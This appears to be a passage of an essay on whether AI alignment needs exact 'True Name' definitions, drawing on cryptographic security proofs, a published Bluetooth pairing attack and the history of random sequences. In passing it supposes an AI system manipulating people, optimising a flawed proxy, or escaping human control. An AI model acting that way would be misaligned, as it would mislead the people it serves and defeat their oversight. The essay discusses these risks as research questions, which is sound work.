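Another commenter objected that no physical device reaches exactly zero mutual information, and that no finite test could confirm it if one did. If two unrelated fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those tosses is 0.92 bits, although the true value is 0.

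Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation", and gave a short proof. Let u(x) be the true utility of an option x, meaning how good it really is, and let p(x) be the score that the proxy gives it. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε:

|p(x) − u(x)| ≤ ε for every x.

Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

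u(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest score. So choosing by the proxy loses at most 2ε, however thorough the search. The loss can come close to 2ε. If an option worth 10 scores 9 and an option worth 8.01 scores 9.01, both errors are 1, but choosing by the proxy selects the worse option and loses 1.99.

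The proof requires the error to be small for every x, but experience covers only some values of x. Suppose that p(x) = x and u(x) = x − x²/100, and that people have only encountered options between 0 and 10. Within that range the error is at most 1. The table shows what happens when the search covers a wider range.

| Options searched | Option the proxy picks | Its true utility | Best true utility available | Largest error (ε) |
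|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 to 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 0 to 200 | 200 | −200 | 25 | 400 |

The bound still holds in the last row, but it allows a loss of 800, so it offers no useful protection. Widening the search improves the outcome at first, and someone who has seen only options up to 10 cannot tell where it will start to get worse.

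A definition can work on familiar examples and fail on unfamiliar ones. Taking all intermediate values was a good test of continuity for the curves people usually drew, but sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, passes that test and is discontinuous at 0. So a definition's success on known examples is weak evidence that it will hold up when people search for new ones.

Wentworth's reply to the radio example is less complete. Even a device that leaks only a thousandth of a bit per transmission could leak up to 1,000 bits over a million transmissions, far more than a 128-bit key contains, so engineers need a limit on the total leak. Wentworth compared their task to writing software that avoids infinite loops, which programmers manage even though no general method can detect every such loop. His critic answered that programmers can read their code, while engineers can only take samples from a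 physical device.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from the same law but reaches a different conclusion. It describes a strong Goodhart regime, in which true utility falls as the proxy rises, possibly without limit, and the authors think this is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Whether it occurs depends on how the errors are distributed. If utility and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, an option with a proxy score of 6 has an average true utility of 3, and one with a score of 10 has an average of 5, so searching for higher scores still increases true utility on average. If very large errors are much more common than very large utilities, the top scores come almost entirely from error.

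Maier and colleagues also argue that a perfect definition would not be enough. Data and computing power are finite, so a trained system never fully satisfies its objective, even a correctly specified one. They want to limit how strongly developers optimise. If they are right, a True Name for human values would remove only the errors that come from specifying the wrong objective. A True Name for "goal" might be more useful because it could help researchers detect where a system falls short of its objective.

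### Whether the right concept exists

One success in information theory does not show that "human values" or "agent" has a True Name. When readers asked for more examples, Wentworth listed several concepts that were once vague intuitions, including force, pressure, electric charge, probability and continuity. But his list leaves out the notions that people tried to formalise and gave up on.

A commenter suggested several ways the search could fail. Some notions, such as "crab" or "ghost", may be too muddled to have a True Name. A clean formulation may also describe something nobody needs. The commenter's example was tiling agents, an exact mathematical account of agents that build successors and rely on proofs about them. People do not much care whether an AI system can rigorously prove things about its successor. Even a correct theory of the right subject may leave most of the work undone.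 The Standard Model of particle physics covers the physics behind protein folding, but scientists still needed AlphaFold, an AI system, to predict how proteins fold.

Another commenter replied that nearly every concept looks messy at first. Newton's early notes on optics are mostly a list of facts, and it is clear only in hindsight which ones mattered. "Crab" may have no True Name, but the way crab-like creatures use abstractions to achieve their goals may have one. This reply changes the subject, which was Strawson's complaint about explication. Changing the subject does no harm with crabs, but people who want an AI system to respect their values may not accept a tidier substitute for those values.

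Wentworth thinks messiness is usually in people's understanding rather than in the thing they study. As a student he told his adviser that biology was too messy for some of their research goals, but later decided he was completely wrong. He also suggests that human values could be messy while a pointer to them is simple. Nobody can write down everything that makes a nail valuable, but a competitive market where makers have reputations to protect produces good nails anyway. A critic answered that this works only while factory owners are not too clever. Wentworth replied that economists know when the pointer will fail because they have a formal theory of markets. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it offers little reassurance to people planning for very clever AI systems.

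He concedes that markets produced good nails long before anyone had that theory, and that one-time pad encryption, which uses a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone proved it. By the same reasoning, researchers might stumble on a way to align AI. He answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, sometimes disastrously, because without the right concept they struggled to tell which parts of a design mattered.

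Steven Byrnes makes a more detailed case against one True Name in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He wants to distinguish an AI system that manipulates a person from one that gives her good advice. One proposal compares what she wants after talking to the system with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information can change what people want, so this test would count plain facts as manipulation. Another proposal is that the system should not care what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks that nobody can explain a difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it, and that a person's beliefs are entangled with her desires.

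Byrnes traces the trouble to the everyday idea that decisions come from a free will that nothing else causes. The better a system can predict a person, the less sense that idea makes. He guesses that manipulation, corrigibility and related notions have no True Name, or none that would help with alignment. This seems a more serious problem than "crab", because learning more would undermine the notion instead of making it more precise. A commenter suggested an indirect reason to think some workable form of non-manipulation should exist: a capable AI system probably has to divide problems among parts of itself, and those parts must somehow avoid hijacking one another. Byrnes replied that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in mind while they work on part of it, but this does not define non-manipulation.

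### How anyone would recognise it

Even if the right concept exists, researchers may have to work with wrong ones before they can recognise it. Seidel found uniform convergence by examining a failed proof. Mutual information looks like the obvious choice today because Claude Shannon and others have proved the theorems that show what it measures.

Wentworth answers with an imagined search for the True Name of force in 1665. The researcher starts from everyday pushes and pulls, and notices that heavier objects are harder to push and that a stronger push makes an object accelerate more. This suggests a relation between force, mass and acceleration, so the researcher next needs to define acceleration exactly. The researcher could immediately define force by how far it stretches a spring, but would have little reason to trust that definition in other situations. Physicists trust the modern concept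 because experiments reliably confirm that force equals mass times acceleration. In this account, concepts support one another, and finding one makes the next easier to find.

The same reasoning explains why a search for human values leads to questions that seem remote from them. In a dialogue by Wentworth, a philosopher begins with Alice and Bob, who both want an apple, and proposes a utility function to formalise "want". The function's inputs are variables in Alice's model of the world, which raises the question of what makes one of those variables correspond to a real apple.

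The actual history of force was less tidy. Newton clearly separated mass from weight only in 1687. A year earlier, Leibniz had argued against Descartes's followers that the force of a moving body depends on the square of its speed, not on the speed itself, and the dispute lasted for decades. Physicists now treat momentum and energy as separate quantities and call neither force. One commenter on Wentworth's essay expected that a search for the True Name of X would often end with a formula for something else, and that "X" would turn out to have been a misleading label.

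The essay also proposes an "acid test" for candidate definitions. Researchers should show, both mathematically and empirically, that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect of the concept. Running this test requires writing down a candidate and trying to prove things about it, and most candidates will presumably fail. So the search for True Names includes much of what Lakatos recommended. But Lakatos would develop a theory around a candidate that hasn't yet passed, while Wentworth's argument implies that nobody should let the safety of a powerful AI system depend on one.

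Wentworth also had to revise his definition of "True Name". He originally required a "sufficiently precise" formulation. A commenter objected that True Names seemed notable for their generality, and that surviving optimization pressure was probably a consequence of whatever makes them right. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness was not the right definition of a True Name either.

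### Recent versions, and what would count against them

Altair's *Agent foundations* compares the search for the right concept to the discovery of computability. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the general nature of computation, without knowing about transistors, if they had believed the world depended on it, but that Archimedes could not have, because he lacked the experience that would have led him to the idea of a computing machine. The right concept can also be hard to recognize, as when Kurt Gödel at first refused to accept Alonzo Church's definition of computability.

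A critic of Altair objected that most elegant mathematics never becomes useful, so elegance is a poor guide. A defender replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed concepts and predictions that came largely from thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested them. The examples support both sides, because scientists developed the concepts largely by thinking and then used observation to decide which ones to keep.

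*Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) argues that people must use thought experiments to get their definitions right in advance, because if a superintelligent system escapes human control, they cannot learn from the mistake and try again. The essay rejects several existing models of agents, including utility maximisers, and proposes "outcome influencing systems" instead. The danger makes the right concept more valuable without making thought experiments any better at finding it.

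People who hold the view also disagree about where to look. Orthogonal, a research organisation, argued in 2023 that a powerful AI system's goal must consist entirely of mathematics, because the system's own concepts may break and re-form as it learns. Wentworth hopes to find a suitable goal among those concepts. He expects different minds to share many of them, and in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, he illustrates why with a box of gas. Collisions magnify any uncertainty about the molecules until only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction, so any observer, however intelligent, would do best to describe the gas by those quantities.

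His main formal result so far is the natural latent, which is roughly a summary that one can recover from different parts of a system and that accounts for what the parts have in common. For example, one can estimate the energy of a gas from any sizeable portion of it. He calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem and admits that he does not know what the next one will be. Commenters complained that he was generalising from toy cases, and one compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy.

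His programme allows for evidence against it. He wants to train neural networks of different designs on data from the physical world and check whether they learn the same concepts. If they consistently learned different concepts, the hope that minds converge would look weak. Proofs can also count against particular True Names. Kenneth Arrow and others showed that plausible requirements for combining people's preferences conflict, which rules out the simplest notions of collective values. If ordinary oversight kept increasingly capable systems safe, alignment would not need True Names even if they exist.

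Wentworth also accepts that if many able people with strong incentives failed to find a clean formulation, their failure would be evidence of real messiness. He thinks such evidence is usually weak at present, because few people have the skill. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) complains that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but that nobody has shown the goal to be unattainable. A critic might show this by listing every level at which agency could be defined, from pure mathematics down to particular hardware, and showing that no definition has enough content for the proofs researchers want. Without such an argument, researchers can always explain a failed search by saying that the right idea is still to come, so they have no obvious point at which to stop looking.

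## The case that formal definitions mislead or can wait

If the search for the right concept has no obvious end, theorists might decide to rely less on formal definitions. One argument for doing so is that people trust theorems about flawed definitions more than they should. A separate argument is that researchers can make progress without defining their terms, and will write better definitions once they know more. Someone who accepts the first argument may still want definitions early, as long as people treat the resulting theorems with caution.

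### Proofs that people trust too much

Cryptographers often publish a mathematical proof that an encryption method or protocol is secure. Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have criticised this practice since 2004. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they divide such a proof into four parts. The proof describes the protocol, defines what the attacker can do and wants to achieve, states assumptions (for example, that factoring large numbers is hard), and shows that a successful attack would mean that one of the assumptions is false.

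A security proof can fail because its description of the system omits a check that real devices need, its definition gives the attacker too little power, an assumption is false, or the reasoning contains a mistake. Even a correct theorem can guarantee almost nothing. One theorem supporting a newer kind of encryption shows that if an attacker can solve a certain problem in T steps, a quantum computer can solve a second, supposedly hard problem. But for one realistic choice of parameters, the quantum computer would need 2^504 × T steps. If it could solve the second problem that fast without the attacker's method, the theorem gives no assurance that the first problem is hard.

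Their clearest example of a faulty definition concerns digital signatures. The standard definition, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a person's signature on a new message. It doesn't prevent someone from claiming another person's signature as his own, which nobody had a reason to do with signatures on paper. But suppose Alice enters an online lottery by signing her chosen number, and wins. With some signature schemes that meet the definition, Bob can then create a key that makes Alice's signature look like his, and claim the prize. In 2015 researchers found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The attack would have given an attacker a valid certificate for any website, but the designers fixed the protocol before using it. The 1984 definition suited the uses people had in mind at the time,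 much as Euler's formula suited the solids that geometers had in mind in 1750, but with signatures an attacker can gain by finding a case the definition doesn't cover.

Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call a security proof an "argument", because any educated person may examine and doubt an argument. To them, "proof" suggests complete certainty and a long technical text that outsiders needn't read or question. They quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who wrote about two decades earlier that such proofs rule out even shortcuts "we have not yet even imagined", and reply that this has repeatedly turned out to be false.

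They object to what people tell the public once a protocol has a proof, but they do not want to abandon proofs. In their view, proofs rule out some kinds of attack and force designers to be precise, and a failed attempt at a proof may point to a weakness in the protocol.

The critics' evidence consists mostly of failures, so it cannot show how often proofs mislead or whether protocols without proofs do better. Some flawed definitions were easy to repair. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) recalls that he and Mihir Bellare once defined secure key distribution by a test that had to be the attacker's last action. Because the definition was explicit, Charles Rackoff was soon able to show that it was too weak for some applications, and removing the restriction solved the problem.

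### The Bluetooth proof

When someone pairs two Bluetooth devices, the devices agree on a secret key. In one mode, each then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. This should expose an attacker who alters messages between the devices, and the standard aimed to limit such an attacker's chance of success to one in a million. In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009), Lindell offered "a rigorous proof" that this mode was secure, given suitable assumptions about its cryptographic functions.

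The devices use an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) for which

y² = x³ + ax + b,

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. A rule for adding points makes it possible to multiply a point by a whole number. Both devices know a starting point P. One picks a secret number m and sends the point mP, while the other picks n and sends nP. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at mnP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the key. An eavesdropper who sees only mP and nP has no feasible way to work it out.

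Nine years after Lindell's proof, Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* described an attack that sets the y-coordinate of both points to 0 in transit.

1. The altered point Q = (x, 0) is not on the agreed curve. It is on a curve with a different b, but the formulas for adding points don't use b, so the device calculates as usual.
2. A point with y = 0 is its own opposite, so Q + Q is the curve's zero point. Every even multiple of Q is therefore zero, and every odd multiple is Q itself.
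3. Each secret number is even half the time. Both are even with probability ½ × ½, or 25 per cent, and then both devices compute the same key, which the attacker knows.
4. The six-digit numbers depend on the x-coordinates and on some random values, but not on the y-coordinates. They still match, so the owner approves the connection.

If either secret number is odd, the pairing fails. An attacker who keeps intercepting messages can raise the success rate to 50 per cent. The attack worked on chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel, and on Android's Bluetooth software. Biham and Neumann (2019) report in the published version of *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* that the vendors they informed patched their products and that the specification changed.

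Lindell had proved a slightly different protocol secure. He treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates, so the six-digit numbers in his version depended on each whole point. Changing a y-coordinate in that version would make the two devices display different numbers in all but about one case in a million. Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, confirm the mismatch and find it in a later proof too. They also point out that Lindell identified each session by the points the devices exchange, although the standard lets a device reuse a point in several pairings.

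Koblitz and Menezes therefore classify this case as a faulty description of the protocol, and discuss faulty definitions separately. A better definition would not have prevented the mistake, because the real protocol is broken under any sensible definition of secure key exchange: an attacker can learn the key without the owner noticing. Somebody needed to compare the protocol in the proof with the one in the standard. Devices could also have checked that each point they received was on the curve, but the standard made this only one of three optional safeguards. Most manufacturers chose to change their secret numbers regularly instead, which does not stop this attack.

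So the case is poor evidence against provisional definitions, but it shows a danger that remains even when the definition is right. If Wentworth found a True Name for "goal" and somebody proved that agents with certain goals are safe, the theorem would not guarantee the safety of a trained system that differed from those agents in a detail the proof left out.

### Doing without definitions

Karl Popper gave the classic argument for leaving terms undefined in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A definition explains a term using other terms, so anyone who insists on defining everything will never finish. Popper thought that scientists read definitions from right to left. They take "A puppy is a young dog" to answer "What shall we call a young dog?" rather than "What is a puppy?", so "puppy" is only an abbreviation. Terms need only as much precision as the problem demands. Geologists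 can study sand dunes without deciding how high a heap of sand must be to count as one, and if a problem calls for more precision, they can specify dunes between 4 and 30 feet high.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a similar position in an online discussion with Wei Dai. Christiano called an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Dai asked for something more formal, and suggested measuring what fraction of the greatest possible value the system would achieve with infinite computing power. Christiano answered that this would show nothing about how the system behaves with the computing power it has. He thought precise definitions were useful but less urgent than progress on the problem, and that progress would make them easier to write. Dai objected that it was hard to help when he did not know what the words meant. Others used "alignment" for a much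 broader set of problems, so readers could think Christiano's methods were supposed to solve all of them. Christiano then wrote a post to clarify his meaning, still in ordinary language. This is roughly what Popper recommends, since Christiano added precision to clear up a particular misunderstanding.

In a debate about goal-directed AI, another researcher doubted that "agency" would ever have a formal definition, any more than "table" or "democracy" does. The researcher suggested treating it as a loose cluster of traits and studying which of them make a system dangerous.

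The anonymous critic who wrote long comments under Altair's *Agent foundations* in August 2025, and who describes himself as an outsider to AI safety, goes further and disputes Altair's view that experiments are of no use. He argues that humans and current AI models are at least somewhat agent-like, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either is unlikely to fit the first powerful AI systems, which may be a tangle of parts with no clearly separate goal. He thinks researchers should first find out how far those systems behave like agents at all, and that this takes data. He also complains that theorems give the field an unearned appearance of rigour, but researchers could answer that complaint without experiments, by making more modest claims.

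He supports his case with an older remark by Richard Ngo, who had argued that simple equations work for the planets but probably not for what makes people happy or start-ups succeed. Ngo joined the discussion to say that he had changed his mind and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years of work he did not have one, and he thought it might take a few more years. His answer is a reasonable account of early research, but outsiders can't use it to tell whether he is making slow progress or none at all.

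### Garbled circuits

The history of garbled circuits is close to a test of whether a formal definition can wait. Garbled circuits are the best-known way of scrambling a computation to hide its inputs, and Andrew Yao described the idea in talks in the 1980s. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. One of them writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logic gates. For every wire he chooses two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. He then scrambles each gate so that someone holding one string for each of the gate's input wires can work out only the correct string for its output wire. The other millionaire receives the scrambled circuit and one string for each of the circuit's input wires, works through the gates, and learns only the final answer.

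For about 25 years, nobody defined what a garbled circuit was supposed to achieve. In *Garbling Schemes*, Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway (2012) attribute this to the habit of seeing garbling as a technique rather than a goal. Rogaway says more than a thousand papers have used garbling, though he does not say how many came before the definition. Even without a definition, researchers in those years applied garbling to computations other than circuits, and used it to build programs that run only once and ways to check work done by an untrusted computer.

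The 2012 definition of privacy is based on a guessing game. An attacker chooses two computations, each with an input, that give the same output and match in everything the method is allowed to leak. She receives a scrambled version of one of them, picked by a coin toss, and must guess which one it is. The method is private if no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than chance.

Writing this down exposed a question that earlier authors had overlooked. In the game, the attacker chooses the inputs before she sees anything scrambled. But the buyer of a run-once program receives the scrambled program first and can then choose an input that depends on it. *The Garbling Papers*, Rogaway and his coauthors' web page summarising their work, lists two earlier works whose proofs have gaps on this point, one from 2008 on run-once programs and one from 2010 on outsourcing computations. Rogaway says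 that papers made incorrect claims when they assumed ordinary garbling was secure against such attackers. Other researchers later proved, under idealised assumptions, that several existing methods do resist them, so in some cases the method was sound even though the proof was wrong.

The definition also led to faster methods. Rogaway and his colleagues cut the time to about 7.5 nanoseconds per gate, and he gives much of the credit to their clean formal description of circuits. Researchers might have reached that speed earlier if someone had written the definition sooner.

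### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect whether anyone has forged or altered it. Practitioners had wanted this for decades, but nobody defined it until 2000. Rogaway thinks this was mainly because nobody noticed that a definition was missing. Cryptographers had definitions of secrecy and authenticity, and assumed that a designer who wanted both could simply combine a method for each.

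Methods that each meet their own definition can fail when combined. To make a message authentic, the sender attaches a tag, a short string that only someone with the key can compute. The definition of authenticity requires tags to be hard to forge but not to hide anything, so a tag that meets it could contain the first letter of the message. If the sender encrypts the message and attaches that tag unencrypted, the tag reveals the first letter.

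The new definition used two contests to test the combined method. In one, the attacker chooses messages and must tell their encrypted versions from random strings. In the other, she sees encrypted versions of messages she chose and must produce a new encrypted message that the receiver would accept. The method counts as secure if both contests are practically impossible to win.

Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency (NSA) released its own method, dual counter mode, which it said had taken a year and a half of work. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke it right away, so the attack is unlikely to have needed a talent peculiar to Rogaway. He says that he is not a skilled codebreaker, and that his advantage was understanding the definition, which specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. This is his own account, and he had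 worked on such methods for years, so the definition probably does not deserve all the credit. But it was useful here without anyone having to prove a theorem.

### What each argument can claim

Koblitz and Menezes can fairly claim that people overstate what security proofs guarantee, and that attackers can exploit the gap between the claim and the guarantee. The gap comes from the definition in their example of digital signatures, and from carelessly matching a theorem to a product in the case of Bluetooth. Both examples are reasons to state a theorem's limits and check that it describes the system people use. They don't suggest that users would be safer if designers had no definition at all, and the NSA's designers apparently worked without a clear one.

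Garbled circuits are good evidence that research can flourish for decades around an undefined idea. However, garbling was a tool, and cryptographers had separate definitions for many of the goals they used it for, such as computing a joint result without revealing the inputs. They could therefore check the finished protocol even though one of its parts had no definition. "Agent" may be a similar tool in alignment theory, and researchers could leave it vague if they could state precisely what they want from an AI system. "Aligned" is harder to leave vague because it names the goal.

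Popper's rule that a term needs only the precision its problem demands seems right, but authenticated encryption shows how hard it is to follow. Cryptographers already had separate definitions for confidentiality and authenticity, so they had good reason to think they were precise enough. They could see that the combination needed its own definition only when they asked what it was supposed to achieve.

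## Whether a failed definition leaves lasting results: random sequences

For about 200 years, mathematicians calculated probabilities with a definition that later critics called circular. They took the probability of an event to be the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of cases. Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre formulated this ratio in the early eighteenth century, and Pierre-Simon Laplace made it famous. A fair die has six equally likely faces, three of them even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 3/6.

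The definition is circular because "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable". This matters in practice with a loaded die, because its six faces are not equally likely and there are no other obvious cases to count. If a six comes up in a quarter of all throws, its probability should be about 1/4, but the definition gives no way to calculate it.

People could also disagree about which cases were equally likely. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that two random points on a sphere are less than a sixth of a degree apart. Comparing areas on the sphere gives about 2 in a million. Another method divides the great circle through both points into 2,160 equal arcs and counts the two arcs next to the first point, which gives about 9 in 10,000. Émile Borel later showed that the second method is mistaken, but such puzzles added to the dissatisfaction.

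Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, think the old definition can be defended. Its main results outlasted it. Students still learn two rules that De Moivre derived using the definition: one for adding the probabilities of events that cannot both happen, and one for multiplying probabilities to find the chance that two events both happen.

### Von Mises's collectives

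In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a new starting point. He wanted probability theory to study random sequences in the way that geometry studies lines and planes. He called such a sequence a collective. For a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a collective is an infinite sequence that satisfies two axioms:

1. The proportion of 1s among the first N tosses approaches a limit p as N grows.
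2. The proportion of 1s approaches the same p in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a toss by looking only at its number and at the outcomes of earlier tosses.

The probability of heads is then p by definition. Loaded dice are no longer a problem, because the axioms don't require equally likely cases.

The sequence 101010… satisfies the first axiom with p = 1/2, yet nobody would believe that it came from a coin. The second axiom excludes it, because selecting every other toss, beginning with the first, gives 1111…, where the proportion of 1s is 1. A gambler who bet only on those tosses would always win, and von Mises saw the second axiom as ruling out any such gambling system.

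The second axiom is also useful in proofs. Suppose someone selects every toss that follows a 1. By the axiom, a proportion p of the selected tosses are 1s. Since a proportion p of all tosses are 1s, two 1s in a row begin at a proportion p × p of the tosses, which is 1/4 for a fair coin. This is de Moivre's multiplication rule again, derived without counting cases. Von Mises recovered a large part of ordinary probability theory by similar reasoning.

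### Which selection rules count

Von Mises knew he had not proved that collectives exist. The difficulty was the phrase "selection rule". If any set of toss numbers counts as a rule, then for any given sequence, one rule selects exactly the tosses that come up 1, giving 1111…. No sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1 could then satisfy the second axiom.

Von Mises answered that this rule is illegitimate because it uses the outcomes it is supposed to ignore. He did intend to exclude such rules. But a set of numbers is the same set however someone arrived at it, so a formal definition has to specify which rules are allowed.

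Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each in effect proposed allowing only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few outcomes. Sequences that pass this test are easy to construct. One consists of all the binary strings written out in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Anyone who knows the recipe can predict every term, so von Mises rejected these proposals.

Abraham Wald, who belonged to the mathematical seminar in Vienna where Popper presented his ideas in February 1935, found a repair that von Mises accepted. Wald proved that collectives exist for every countable collection of selection rules, meaning one whose rules can be numbered first, second, third and so on. This restriction seemed harmless, since any formal language has only countably many formulas for stating rules. Von Mises and Wald also pointed out that a particular application needs only a few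 rules.

Wald did not say which countable collection to use. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church argued that a roulette player needs a procedure for working out when to bet, and cannot use a system that exists only as an abstract function. He therefore allowed exactly the computable rules, those that a machine could carry out. There are only countably many programs, so Wald's theorem guarantees that sequences random in Church's sense exist. But nobody can write a program that generates one, because the program would also provide a winning rule. Church conceded that this made elementary questions about coins depend on "powerful (and dubious)" methods of proof.

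### Wald's construction and Ville's objection

Before Church published, Jean Ville, a French student in the same Vienna seminar, had found a fault that no choice of countably many rules can repair. The fault shows in Wald's existence proof, which is easy to follow with two rules. Rule A selects every toss that comes directly after a 1, and Rule B selects every odd-numbered toss.

Before writing down each outcome, note which rules select that toss. There are four possible combinations: neither, A only, B only, or both. For each combination, write 1 the first time it occurs, 0 the second time, and keep alternating.

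| Toss | Selected by | Outcome | 1s so far | 0s so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | both | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | A only | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | B only | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | neither | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | both | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | neither | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The same eight outcomes then repeat forever, and half of them are 1s. Rule A selects tosses 2, 3, 4 and 7 of each block, with outcomes 1, 1, 0, 0, and rule B selects tosses 1, 3, 5 and 7, also with outcomes 1, 1, 0, 0. Neither rule changes the proportion, so the sequence is a collective with respect to these two rules. It would not be a collective with respect to a third rule that selected the first toss of every block, because that rule would select only 1s. But Wald could add that rule to the list and run the construction again, with eight combinations instead of four.

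The last two columns show the fault. There are as many 0s as 1s by toss 8, but the 0s never outnumber the 1s. This holds for any finite list of rules, because the outcomes within each combination alternate and begin with 1, so each 0 can be paired with a different earlier 1. The proportion of 1s therefore never falls below 1/2.

An infinite list of rules gives infinitely many combinations, and a combination that occurs only once contributes a 1 with no 0 to match it. Bringing in the rules one at a time does not always solve this, as Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2006) explain in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*. A rule might select almost nothing at first, and later select one toss in each stage, always together with the newest rule. Each of those tosses would then have a new combination and come out as 1.

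Their solution is to ignore later rules until the earlier ones have selected enough tosses. With i rules in play there are at most 2^i combinations, and so at most 2^i unmatched 1s. They wait until a rule has selected more than 3^i tosses before considering it alongside the next one. Since (2/3)^i shrinks towards zero, the unmatched 1s stop affecting the proportion. (They built the mirror image, in which the 0s stay ahead, but the argument is the same.)

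A real coin does not behave like this. The probability that the 1s have never been behind is about 8 per cent after 100 tosses, about 0.8 per cent after 10,000, and it approaches zero as the tosses continue. A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm is more specific. With probability one, the number of 1s in n tosses of a fair coin rises above n/2 infinitely often, and falls below it infinitely often, by nearly

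√(n ln ln n / 2),

which is about 1,150 when n is a million.

Ville announced in 1936, without examples or proofs, that no countable collection of selection rules can exclude every property that has probability zero. The example of a proportion that stays on one side of 1/2 first appeared in print in 1938, in a paper by his supervisor, Maurice Fréchet, and Ville published his own proof in 1939. For any countable collection of rules, some sequence passes them all although its proportion of 1s never falls below 1/2. Adding rules therefore cannot solve the problem, and neither can Church's choice of the computable ones. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen point out in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that Wald's construction already produces such a sequence. The proof that had shown von Mises's definition to be consistent thus also contained a counterexample to it, much as Cauchy's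 proof about polyhedra contained the conditions that his theorem lacked.

### Martingales

Ville also offered a replacement. A selection rule lets a gambler choose when to bet, but real gamblers can also choose how much. Write m(x) for a gambler's capital after the outcomes x, and write x1 and x0 for x followed by a 1 or a 0. If she bets at even odds, she gains on one outcome exactly what she would lose on the other, so

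m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2.

Ville called any function that satisfies this equation a martingale. The gambler starts with 1 unit and never bets more than she has, so m is never negative. A sequence fails her test if her capital grows without limit as she bets on it.

Suppose she wants to win against sequences in which the 0s never outnumber the 1s at any point. Six of the 16 possible results of four tosses qualify: 1111, 1110, 1101, 1100, 1011 and 1010. She can make sure she ends with 16/6 = 8/3 units if any of the six occurs.

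1. All six begin with 1, so she bets everything on 1. If she wins, she has 2 units.
2. She bets 2/3 of a unit on 1 again. If she wins, she has 8/3 and stops, because two more tosses cannot put the 1s behind.
3. If she loses the second bet, she has 4/3 left. Only results that continue with a 1 are still on her list, so she bets it all on 1. If she wins, she again has 8/3.

The same method works for any event settled after a fixed number of tosses. If the event has probability ε, she can multiply her money by 1/ε whenever it occurs, by keeping her capital equal to the event's current probability divided by ε. Against a sequence whose 1s stay level with or ahead of the 0s for 10,000 tosses, she would end with about 125 units.

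To exclude a property of probability zero completely, she combines infinitely many strategies. A property has probability zero if, for every ε > 0, an event of probability at most ε covers all the sequences that have it. She chooses covering events with probabilities of at most 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. She puts 1/2 of her starting money into a strategy against the first event, 1/4 into one against the second, and so on. If the sequence has the property, strategy number k eventually multiplies its share of 1/2^k by at least 4^k, to at least 2^k, so her total passes every limit. Because a sum of martingales is a martingale, a single betting strategy can exclude any given property of probability zero, including the one that countably many selection rules could not exclude.

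### Whether the theorem refutes the definition

Fréchet used Ville's result in a general attack on collectives when the leading probabilists met in Geneva in October 1937. Von Mises was absent, but he replied in the published proceedings that he accepted the theorem and did not see it as an objection. Wald complained that critics who had once said the theory excluded too many sequences now said it excluded too few.

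Michiel van Lambalgen defends von Mises in *Roots of Randomness* (1987). He points out that von Mises used infinite sequences only as a convenient idealisation of long finite ones. Everything probability theory predicts about finite runs of tosses, including a finite version of the law of the iterated logarithm, follows from his axioms. Ville's sequence is abnormal only in its behaviour over infinitely many tosses, which nobody will observe.

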